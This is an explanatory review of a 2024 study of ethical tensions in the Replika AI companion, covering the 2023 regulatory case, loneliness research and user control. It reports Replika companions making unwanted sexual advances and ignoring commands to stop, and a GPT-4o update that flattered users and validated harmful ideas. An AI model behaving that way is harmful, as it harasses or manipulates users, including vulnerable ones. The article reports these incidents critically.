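# Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship: The Replika Study by Ciriello, Hannon, Chen and Vaast

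## What did the study examine, and how?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Most are built for that purpose, and Replika, an app from the San Francisco company Luka, is probably the best known. In *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, Raffaele Ciriello, Oliver Hannon, Angelina Ying Chen and Emmanuelle Vaast used Replika as a case study to examine the ethical difficulties of such relationships. They presented the ten-page paper at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in Honolulu in January 2024.

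The paper belongs to information systems research, a field that studies how people and organisations use digital technology and how that use changes them. Much of this research is done in business schools. A University of Sydney seminar announcement, *Dialectics in Information Systems Research* (2021), lists Ciriello as a lecturer in business information systems with publications on digital innovation and blockchain. The paper reflects this background by treating Replika as a service with a provider, customers and a regulator, as well as something people talk to.

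Ciriello, Hannon, Chen and Vaast identify three tensions, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) briefly summarises. In the Companionship-Alienation Irony, a companion may directly ease loneliness while drawing its user away from people. In the Autonomy-Control Paradox, users want freedom in their AI relationships but need the developer to impose ethical controls. The Utility-Ethicality Dilemma is the company's conflict between business gains and ethical principles. The researchers also question personification, the habit of treating or presenting an AI system as if it were a person, and offer the paper as a basis for studying "artificial emotional intelligence", AI that recognises, imitates or responds to human emotion. This account is based on the study's published abstract and later papers that describe it.

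### Replika and how it earns money

Replika grew out of a memorial to Roman Mazurenko, a friend of Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the app's developer, Luka. After he died, Kuyda fed their text logs into a neural network, and by 2016 she had a chatbot that could mimic how he wrote, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Replika followed about a year later. Kuyda has said that people scripted most of the early app by hand, with some help from AI, and that it later shifted heavily towards generated text. By early 2023 the app ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, as Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reported. But Luka claimed to design proprietary models, according to a decision on Replika by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

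A new Replika user picks a name, a gender and an animated figure for the chatbot, then chooses whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka promoted Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety, learn to cope with stress and look for love.

Ordinary chat on Replika is free. The app makes money from subscriptions and from small purchases that change the companion's appearance. An academic who tried it for The Conversation in early 2023 found it flirtatious within a few sessions. When the academic asked whether it had deeper romantic feelings, they learned that talking about this required a yearly subscription of US$70. Subscribers got erotic roleplay, meaning sexual text exchanges with the companion, and "spicy selfies" of it. Voice calls and augmented reality were also paid features.

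So users had to start paying at roughly the point where a friendship turns into a romance. Luka told the Garante that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing, which leaves subscriptions and add-ons as its visible income. The company did use users' ratings of replies, along with snippets of the surrounding chat, to improve its language model, after removing names and other identifiers.

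Luka also heavily promoted Replika's romantic side. In late 2022, PC Gamer's reporter saw a series of social media advertisements that promised "hot roleplay" and "NSFW pics". A company representative later said that one poorly executed advertisement had run for less than two weeks. The reporter thought this understated the number of advertisements and their reach.

Replika was an understandable choice for a study of ethical conflict. It had over 10 million users, according to Ciriello and colleagues, a regulator had intervened, and a large community of users had argued in public about what the company owed them. Ekandjo (2026), in *Understanding Human Companionship with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of information systems studies of Replika, calls it the most prominent, controversial and extensively studied of the companions. But a case with so much open conflict is a poor guide to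 how the average user gets on with the average companion.

### The events of 2023 and the Italian case

The trouble began late in 2022, when some users complained that even the free version of Replika was sending them unwanted sexual messages. In January 2023 Vice reported on companions that made advances or asked users to undress. "My AI sexually harassed me," one reviewer wrote. Some of the people Vice interviewed thought the new tone degraded the app and suspected it was motivated by profit.

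On 2 February 2023 the Garante issued an urgent order against Luka, the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and to emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante then established that Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. The app did not block users even when they said they were minors. The stated age limits also conflicted, since the app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms barred only children under 13 and allowed older minors to use it with a parent's permission.

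The legal argument was based on data protection. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how it used children's data, so the Garante could hardly tell what legal basis the company relied on. A contract could not be the basis for using children's data, because minors in Italy cannot validly enter a contract for this kind of service. Improving mood was the app's main selling point, but the Garante also held that features meant to affect a person's mood could increase the risk to fragile users.

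The order required Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and called for a report within 20 days on the steps it had taken. Because a chatbot cannot reply to users without processing what they write, the order was in effect a ban, and Reuters reported it as one in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). Luka blocked the app and its website in Italy. The order did not require Luka to remove sexual content for users elsewhere.

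Yet within days, users in all countries were reporting that erotic roleplay had gone. Companions that used to respond eagerly now changed the subject. Luka had made no announcement. The Conversation's writer wrote that the change appeared linked to the Italian ruling. Kuyda gave Vice another reason on 17 February. She said the company had realised that it was hard to make unfiltered models "safe for everyone", and that Replika had never been meant for erotic use. Users responded by pointing to Replika's advertisements. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

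Users distressed by the missing feature wrote on the unofficial Replika forum on Reddit that Luka had "lobotomized" their companions, and some wrote farewells to them. One mourned "a loving companion who was happy and excited to see me". Some said their simulated relationships had sustained their mental health. A moderator posted links to suicide prevention resources. One-star reviews lowered the app's rating on Google's store to 3.3 in the PC Gamer reporter's region. Some users also insisted that conversation had become worse on every topic, but the reporter had never used the earlier version and could not confirm this.

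Luka first said it would not reverse the filters, but then partly did. On 31 March 2023 it wrote to the Garante that it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already active users on 1 February, one day before the Italian order. The date is some evidence that Luka connected the cut-off to the order, although it may simply have been the last day the old feature worked normally.

Luka proposed stricter terms for Italy: a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. The payment card would also serve as a check on the user's age. This is convenient for Luka, because the child-safety measure would also bring in revenue.

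The Garante suspended its block on 22 June 2023 and attached six conditions. Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered
- put an age gate on every registration page
- stop a minor whom the gate had refused from trying again with another date of birth
- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights
- submit a plan for keeping under-18s out
- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies

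Luka reported in July that it had complied, with a 24-hour lockout for refused minors.

Almost two years later, on 10 April 2025, the Garante decided to fine Luka €5 million, which it announced on 19 May in its press release *AI* (2025). It found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had run no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient in several respects. The Garante opened a new investigation into how the company had trained its language model, and its notice listed an appeal against the fine as pending.

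The Garante based the fine on findings about paperwork and children. It made no finding there about the adults who had lost a partner overnight, and data protection law would have been an odd way to address their loss. The 2024 paper appeared sixteen months before the fine was announced, so its mention of "regulatory scrutiny" refers to earlier events.

### Dialectical inquiry

Ciriello, Hannon, Chen and Vaast call their method a dialectical inquiry, which is a qualitative study of a subject through the opposing forces or claims within it. The idea comes from philosophy, mainly from Hegel and Marx. J. Kenneth Benson's 1977 article on organisations draws heavily on Marx and Engels. Oxford Bibliographies' *Organizational Paradox* lists it as an early introduction to thinking of organisations as sets of opposing tendencies that change over time.

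Ciriello had already helped to develop principles for using dialectical inquiry in information systems research. In *Dialectical Inquiry in Information Systems Research*, Ciriello and Mathiassen (2022) complained that researchers in the field used the method only sporadically and had no guidance on how to apply or judge it. The two analysed the general literature on dialectics and 63 information systems publications from 18 journals over three decades, and drew six principles from them. Each principle had to have roots in dialectical philosophy and examples in published work, and to be clearly distinct from the others.

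A workshop the pair ran a year earlier, also titled *Dialectical Inquiry in Information Systems Research* (2021), set out the sequence of work more plainly. Participants would learn to select and frame a suitable case, analyse it with dialectical concepts, and then reflect on what the method can and cannot do. In *Sexbots and Rock&Roll*, a later study of sex robots, Rubinsztein and Ciriello (2024) called one stage "delineation" and reported preliminary findings from it that the technology could both help people flourish and make harmful behaviour worse.

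Replika can illustrate the sequence. Selecting the case means finding one in which people make demands that can't all be fully met. Framing it means stating the two poles, for example the user's freedom and the provider's control. In dialectical thinking, the poles act on each other and something new comes out of the conflict, so the analysis has to trace that process rather than just list arguments for and against. The 2023 episode fits this pattern fairly well. Erotic roleplay brought Luka subscribers and deepened their attachment. When Luka withdrew the feature, that attachment made the loss painful, and the pain led to public pressure. Luka then restored the feature only for users who had joined before February, which settled one dispute but created a new division between them and later users.

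The last stage, reflection on limits, is important because a researcher who sets out to find opposites will usually find some. The method offers no obvious way to test whether three is the right number of tensions, or whether another team would have drawn the same three from the same documents. Ciriello and Mathiassen saw the general problem, since they complained partly about the lack of guidance on evaluation. The six principles can make such a study more orderly, but a reader cannot use them to judge whether a given pair of poles is the important one.

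The abstract of *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* labels each tension an irony, a paradox or a dilemma, without defining these terms. In everyday English, an irony is an outcome that runs against what was intended or expected, such as a cure for loneliness that leaves people lonelier. A paradox joins two claims that each look true but don't seem able to be true together. A dilemma is a choice in which every option has a drawback for the person choosing.

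The everyday senses fit the first and third tensions well. "Paradox" fits less well, because wanting both freedom from a company and protection by it is not logically impossible; many people want both from their bank. Information systems scholars have noticed this loose usage. Wang, Ciriello and Mathiassen (2023), in *What is paradox in Information Systems research*, reviewed 139 publications and identified six types of engagement with paradoxes, including resolving them, adapting to them and using them to explain something. *Genres of Paradoxical IS Theorising*, an analysis of 142 papers, criticises the use of one English word for both ideas that seem impossible and courses of action that contradict each other. The Autonomy-Control Paradox looks like the second kind. "Irony" also seems to have a stronger meaning here than in ordinary speech, since the research team's 2025 follow-up, *A.I.,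 All Too Human A.I.*, calls the irony "irreconcilable", which would mean that no redesign could remove it.

### The 118 documents

Ciriello, Hannon, Chen and Vaast worked from documents and did not interview users themselves. Ekandjo lists 118 documents: 93 social media posts, 13 news articles, 9 academic studies and 3 press releases from Replika. Posts make up almost four fifths of the material and the company's releases under 3%, although news reports such as PC Gamer's also carried the company's statements.

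This material is good for finding out what people were fighting about. Posts written during a dispute record what users demanded, in their own words and before anyone had asked them a leading question. News articles and press releases add the views of the other side. From these sources, a researcher can establish that some users saw the filters as a betrayal, that others had felt harassed before the filters came, and that the company gave safety as its reason for adding them. An ethical analysis depends on identifying such conflicts, which does not require counting the people on each side.

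The data give little support for claims about how common these experiences are. Ninety-three posts are a tiny sample of over 10 million users, and people are more likely to post when something has upset them. Someone who chatted with Replika for a month, got bored and deleted it wouldn't show up in a forum of grieving users. The four kinds of document also aren't fully independent. PC Gamer and The Conversation both took much of their evidence of distress from the same Reddit community, so if the 13 news articles in the dataset resemble these two, their agreement with the posts adds little evidence.

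The study also cannot establish cause and effect. If a lonely person writes about spending every evening with a Replika, the app may have made the loneliness worse, the loneliness may have led to the app, or a divorce may explain both. Even ninety-three such posts could not show which explanation is right. The Companionship-Alienation Irony includes the causal claim that companions draw people away from other people. The documents can show that people believe or fear this, but testing it takes a different kind of study.

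Other researchers have studied Replika in several ways. Ekandjo searched two databases for work on Replika published up to April 2025, found 52 papers and kept the 13 that were empirical and focused on the app. Seven of them used material that users had already put online, so the 2024 paper's data source is not unusual. The most similar study is by Kefi and colleagues, who read app reviews and Reddit discussions closely and found feelings that shifted back and forth between comfort and unease.

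Skjuve and colleagues instead interviewed 25 users up to four times each over 12 weeks. They completed 92 of a possible 100 interviews, so hardly anyone dropped out. Repeated interviews can show how a relationship changes, and the interviewer can ask what a remark meant. But 25 volunteers cannot represent all users, and without a comparison group the researchers could not say what would have happened to the same people without Replika.

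Wahbeh and colleagues took the opposite approach, applying topic modelling to 126,610 app reviews. In this method, software finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, and a researcher then decides what each group is about. This shows roughly how common a subject is among reviewers, which 118 documents cannot do, but it handles tone and contradiction poorly. If a reviewer thanks Replika for its company and curses Luka in the next line, the software may split those words between two groups and lose the mixture that a dialectical inquiry is meant to examine.

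Pentina and colleagues combined interviews with surveys of novice and experienced users. Only Drouin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, comparing undergraduates' chats with the bot to chats with a stranger online or face to face. An experiment is the best of these designs for showing cause, but a first conversation in a laboratory is very different from a year-long romance. More recently, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed and interviewed heavy users of Replika and of ChatGPT. They found people using ChatGPT as a confidant and Replika as a writing assistant, an overlap between the apps that a study of only one could not detect.

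| Study | Material | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ciriello and colleagues | 118 documents | Dialectical inquiry |
| Kefi and colleagues | 1,390 reviews and 20 Reddit discussions | Close reading of online communities |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 92 interviews with 25 users | Repeated interviews over 12 weeks |
| Wahbeh and colleagues | 126,610 reviews | Topic modelling |
| Pentina and colleagues | 14 interviewees; surveys of 62 novice and 123 advanced users | Interviews and surveys |
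| Drouin and colleagues | 274 undergraduates | Controlled experiment |
| Manoli and colleagues | 202 survey responses and 30 interviews | Survey and interviews |

The studies also differ in timing. Skjuve and colleagues published in 2022, and Wahbeh and colleagues presented at the Hawaii conference in January 2023, so both had finished before Replika withdrew erotic roleplay worldwide in February 2023. Their users could complain about glitches and odd replies but could not yet describe the withdrawal. The 2024 paper has weaker data than either study for most purposes, but it has the advantage of covering the moment when the company's control over the relationship became obvious.

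## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it?

The Companionship-Alienation Irony is that AI companions can relieve loneliness but also lead people to lose human contact. Researchers have now tested both effects more directly than the Replika study's 118 documents allowed. Loneliness here means a gap between the company people have and the company they want, so a person can be lonely at a party or content alone.

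An invented example shows how the two effects could add up. Suppose a nightly chat lowers a person's average loneliness for the week by 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and each weekly hour lost with friends or family raises it by 3. Anna chats after her flatmates have gone to bed and gives up one hour with people, so she ends up 3 points less lonely. Ben stays in to chat and gives up four hours, which adds 12 points and leaves him 6 points lonelier. Both got the same relief from the app, so a researcher who asked only how they felt after chatting would count both as successes.

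Anna avoids the irony by protecting her time with people. The tension would be "irreconcilable", as the research team's 2025 follow-up calls it, only if the relief itself caused the loss of human contact. This could happen, because loneliness is unpleasant and pushes people to look for company. If a chat eases Ben's loneliness, he may not bother to ring a friend, even though he has time.

### Can a one-sided bond be companionship?

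The 2024 paper gives what it calls a common definition of companionship, a "mutually supportive and emotionally enriching bond" between two individuals who give each other "a lasting sense of care". Read literally, this probably excludes Replika. The app can produce supportive messages, but it probably has no needs for the user to meet. Knox and colleagues, who quote the definition in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, therefore loosen it. They require only that the AI seem supportive and caring to the human, and they take no position on whether the system gets anything out of the bond.

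Under the looser version, personification is part of the bond, because the user has to see the chatbot as able to give and receive care. Replika's app store listing encouraged this with a promise to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you", as De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*.

Manoli and colleagues found that heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT became deeply attached while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities, a combination they call bounded personhood. For one Replika user, whose post Knox and colleagues reproduce, the bond felt mutual enough to be a burden. The user knew that the companion was a program but had not spoken to it for about a day, troubled by what would happen to it when they were no longer there.

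A one-sided bond can therefore feel like companionship. But friendship may relieve loneliness partly because it lets us be useful to someone. If so, a companion that needs nothing would not provide that part of the relief, however kind its messages are.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, they assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI but believed it was human. Participants answered a three-question loneliness scale before and after.

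| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion and the person each lowered loneliness by about 7 points out of 100. These drops were 0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations, respectively, both small effects. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people.

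The experiment had around 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a fair-sized difference between the AI and the human. The human was also a stranger whom the software had paired with the participant within a minute. The experiment therefore found that a companion can match a short chat with a stranger, but it didn't test whether one can match a friend.

In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell after every daily session, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. But the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. The chatbot users apparently began their sessions about as lonely as the control group, which averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. Loneliness also fell over the week in both groups, and De Freitas and colleagues suspect the daily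 check-ins were the cause.

They also investigated why loneliness fell. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same GPT-4 model: a caring companion called Jessie, an unemotional assistant, or a bot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, but did not fall with the limited bot. How heard people felt explained much more of the difference than how competent they thought the chatbot was. However, Jessie also had a human name and a notice that "Jessie is writing", while the other two labelled each message as AI-generated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a caring tone from the effect of personification.

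Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University and colleagues reached a similar explanation in one qualitative and four quantitative studies, with 1,447 participants in Britain and the United States. According to a ResponseSource press release, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, people who saw their companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive felt that they belonged more and had higher self-esteem, and both were associated with lower loneliness. The headline uses the word "reduce", but the text describes an association. People who are less lonely to begin with may also find it easier to feel accepted by a chatbot.

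### What happens over weeks

Longer trials are less favourable to companions. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss a small effect in either direction. The word games also took as much time as Replika, so comparing the two groups would not reveal any harm from lost time.

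Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with friends and family. The score measured the size of the effect whether it was helpful or harmful, so the finding suggests that personification makes a companion matter more to its user, not that it makes the user more isolated.

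A team from MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal, impersonal or free conversation. At the end they measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

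The first version of the paper reported several small differences between the groups, such as slightly more loneliness after personal conversations. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, and this is the result to rely on. They still found that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but they chose whether to talk for five minutes or 25. The analysis accounted for people's initial loneliness, but someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

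The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In the first version, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, roughly as the irony predicts in the short run. The researchers point out that, without a comparison group, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a one-sentence diary entry each day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the diary, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The lead author had thought the chatbot might do as well as the peer.

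This is consistent with the 15-minute experiment, in which the companion and the stranger did equally well. Two students who text for two weeks get to know each other. They can also help each other, and either could introduce the other to more people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that such introductions may be a benefit human peers have over companions.

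The strongest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in France, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The experiment included 12,365 adults, split about evenly between the two groups, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). People in the AI group rated their conversations as pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

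This result is close to what the irony predicts, and because participants were randomly assigned to talk to the AI, it can't be explained by lonely people choosing chatbots. One conversation a day is also unlikely to take up so much time that people miss dinners. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which would make a person less inclined to go out. But the experiment doesn't show whether people became lonelier because they saw friends less or saw friends less because they felt worse.

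The French result also has limits as evidence about Replika. Participants talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, and mostly lacked the attachment of someone who has built up a companion over a year. With a sample of over 12,000, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The trial used general chatbots, but that doesn't make it irrelevant. *AI Companions*, Linthicum's (2026) report on a Stanford workshop, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

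De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, when the effect should be greatest, while the French team compared people after a month, so both results can be true. A chat could lower loneliness every evening and still leave a person worse off by the end of the month if the relief fades overnight and the missed time with other people adds up. The evidence that companions relieve loneliness is solid but mostly covers hours. The claim that they deepen it now has support from one large experiment, which it lacked when the paper came out in 2024.

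### Lonely people choose companions

Most of the evidence on people who use AI companions by choice is correlational. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which came to 464,687 messages. The survey measured wellbeing with six questions covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging.

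Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the service, although 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who named companionship had lower wellbeing (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was weaker but still negative when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions (−0.32) or from the chats (−0.27). More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the two models based on survey answers.

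Among people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, the link with low wellbeing was stronger for those who chatted more intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship use in other ways, so the evidence for both is weaker than for the main result.

The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Stanford announced it in August 2026 under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. In the announcement, Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack". But the survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that loneliness worsened. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with low wellbeing may be more likely both to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them intensively. Users with smaller social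 networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. In models that included network size, the coefficient for these users was only −0.22, although those models also left out how intensively people chatted.

If lonely people are more likely to sign up for a companion app, loneliness can be much more common among users than non-users even when the app has no effect on anyone. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 15% of the lonely people and 5% of the others sign up. The app then has 70 users, of whom 30, or 43%, are lonely, compared with 18% of the 930 non-users. The French research centre CRÉDOC found a similar gap in a real survey, in which 40% of people who used AI for emotional or relational purposes often or always felt lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. It also found that 17% of people with four or five complaints such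 as insomnia, nervousness or depression used AI in this way, compared with 6% of those with none.

Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The results support both directions, but each on a different measure, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

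An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. A few users may benefit in ways that a loneliness scale would barely capture. In one study that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide.

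By the reasoning in the Anna and Ben example, people with little human contact should gain the most from an AI companion, because they have less contact to lose. According to Osmonbekov, a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot reported a decline in loneliness. But among Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whether people had many close contacts or few.

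## Who should control a companion, and can its maker put users first?

A companion's maker can change it overnight, but the experiments on loneliness treat it as fixed. The Autonomy-Control Paradox is that users want freedom from the maker's control but also need that control to protect them.

When Luka withdrew erotic roleplay in February 2023, its filters protected users who had received unwanted sexual messages from their companions, and any children who had got in without an age check. The filters also hurt adults by cutting them off from a partner they had chosen and often paid for.

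Both complaints are still common. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about romance with AI and classed 665 of them (20.2%) as being about risky or unwanted chatbot behaviour, including persistent or suddenly explicit advances. In other posts, people object to tighter restrictions on sexual, violent or emotionally intense roleplay and recommend platforms with looser moderation.

If the users who want a platonic friend and those who want a romance are mostly different people, letting each user turn off sexual content could resolve much of the conflict, because Luka would not have to choose for either group. The harm in 2023 came partly from Luka applying one rule to everyone.

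But a setting only works if the model follows it. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replikas bringing up sex unprompted and ignoring commands to stop. Kuyda may have meant this difficulty when she said that unfiltered models are hard to make safe. In The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, she adds that somebody may one day make them safe, but that Luka could not yet see how.

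A setting also needs a reliable age check. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a privacy review, the app has started asking users whether they are over 18, but a 15-year-old can lie. And a setting doesn't protect an adult whose own wishes are the problem, such as someone who wants a companion to agree that all their friends are against them. The paradox is hardest to escape here, where freedom and protection conflict within one person.

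In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for users who had verified their age, but it abandoned this "adult mode" in March 2026 (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Lovers*). It did so partly because of concerns about over-attachment and companies' power over intimate conversations. An age check would not have addressed either concern for adults.

### What an update takes away

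Hanson and Bolthouse studied Reddit discussion after the update that removed erotic roleplay and found that users saw the removed features as part of who their companion was. Users called the removal a "betrayal", which implies that somebody owed them something, according to Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. Lange also reports a finding by De Freitas and colleagues that users perceived the updated companion as an entirely different entity. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarizes the 2024 Replika paper as finding that users saw the withdrawal as equivalent to their companion's death.

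Luka's way of filtering conversations may have made this worse. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, a researcher named Rocha says that certain trigger words produced corporate-sounding scripts, sometimes with a legal tone. Users resented and mourned the change because the companion seemed to have a different personality. Luka could have had the companion decline in its usual voice, but that might have hurt more, because a gentle refusal from a partner sounds more like rejection than a company script does.

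Users did not regain their trust in Luka when it restored the feature. A user named Butterworth told Reuters reporter Anna Tong that it felt wonderful to have his companion, Lily Rose, back. But Luka was now planning a separate app for romantic relationships, and Butterworth worried that the developers would forget Lily Rose as an obsolete model. Nothing she said could reassure him, because she had no control over the developers' decisions.

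The Replika dispute also makes companionship look more sexual than it usually is, at least in public. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that sexual content was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships. Companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. Some of these forums ban explicit material and people may censor themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about private use. Still, a maker could upset many users just by changing how a companion talks, without touching sexual content.

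### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI did roughly that in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the episode can help test whether the Replika dispute was limited to companion apps.

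Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, made on X over nine days, and two researchers coded them all. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user who had named a companion Rui wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and moving to another model would not solve the problem for someone who thinks this way.

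Lai then used word lists to score each post from 0 to 3 on how strongly it described a loss of choice. Other lists identified protest about users' rights and protest about a lost relationship.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or implicit (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

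The jump in the last row is based on 16 posts, and Lai calls it suggestive. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific protesters could account for much of the pattern. Saying that a company "forced" a change on you is also close to making a claim about rights, so the link may partly reflect how people phrase complaints.

The last column is more interesting because it shows no clear pattern. Posts with explicit or coercive language about choice were 1.12 times as likely as others to express grief over the relationship, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.96. That interval is too wide to rule out a link, but the grief and the anger about choice may be separate. If so, consulting users before a change might reduce the anger but not the grief.

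The protests support the first half of the paradox better than the second. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as technical progress rather than protection, so removing GPT-4o was not obviously meant to keep any group of users safe. But GPT-4o had already needed OpenAI's intervention once, when an update in April 2025 made it flatter users and validate harmful ideas. OpenAI reversed the update within days, as Lange recounts. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's unusually high rate of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) may have led to deeper connections than its developers intended. Some of what the protesters wanted back may therefore have been a fault in the model.

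Lee and colleagues studied people whose companions run on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They analysed 43 survey responses and 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, and interviewed 13 people. Participants found changes by the platform more disruptive than the influence of their friends, their online community or public opinion. They resisted these changes by writing instructions for how the companion should behave, or by moving it to another company's chatbot. This gives users some control, provided they believe that the companion survives the move.

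### A power that no friend has

Lange argues that the problem lies in the arrangement itself, whatever the provider does with it. A companion appears to be one of two parties to a relationship, but a third party, the provider, decides how it behaves. Lange sets out three conditions that a personal relationship normally meets:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications.
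- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide at will how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally carries on.

A companion fails all three. People do form real bonds under somebody else's authority, as a child does with a nanny whom the parents employ. Lange argues that a companion is different because its provider can replace the model overnight and keep the name, the face and the chat history. Parents can set a nanny's hours, give her rules or dismiss her, but they can't rewrite her temperament. If they want a different temperament, they have to hire a different person, and the child will notice.

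A provider can rewrite how a companion behaves, and the user can't hold the provider to account within the relationship. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". When a friend turns cold, you can ask them why, but a Replika user who asked their companion this in February 2023 wasn't talking to anyone who had made the decision to change it.

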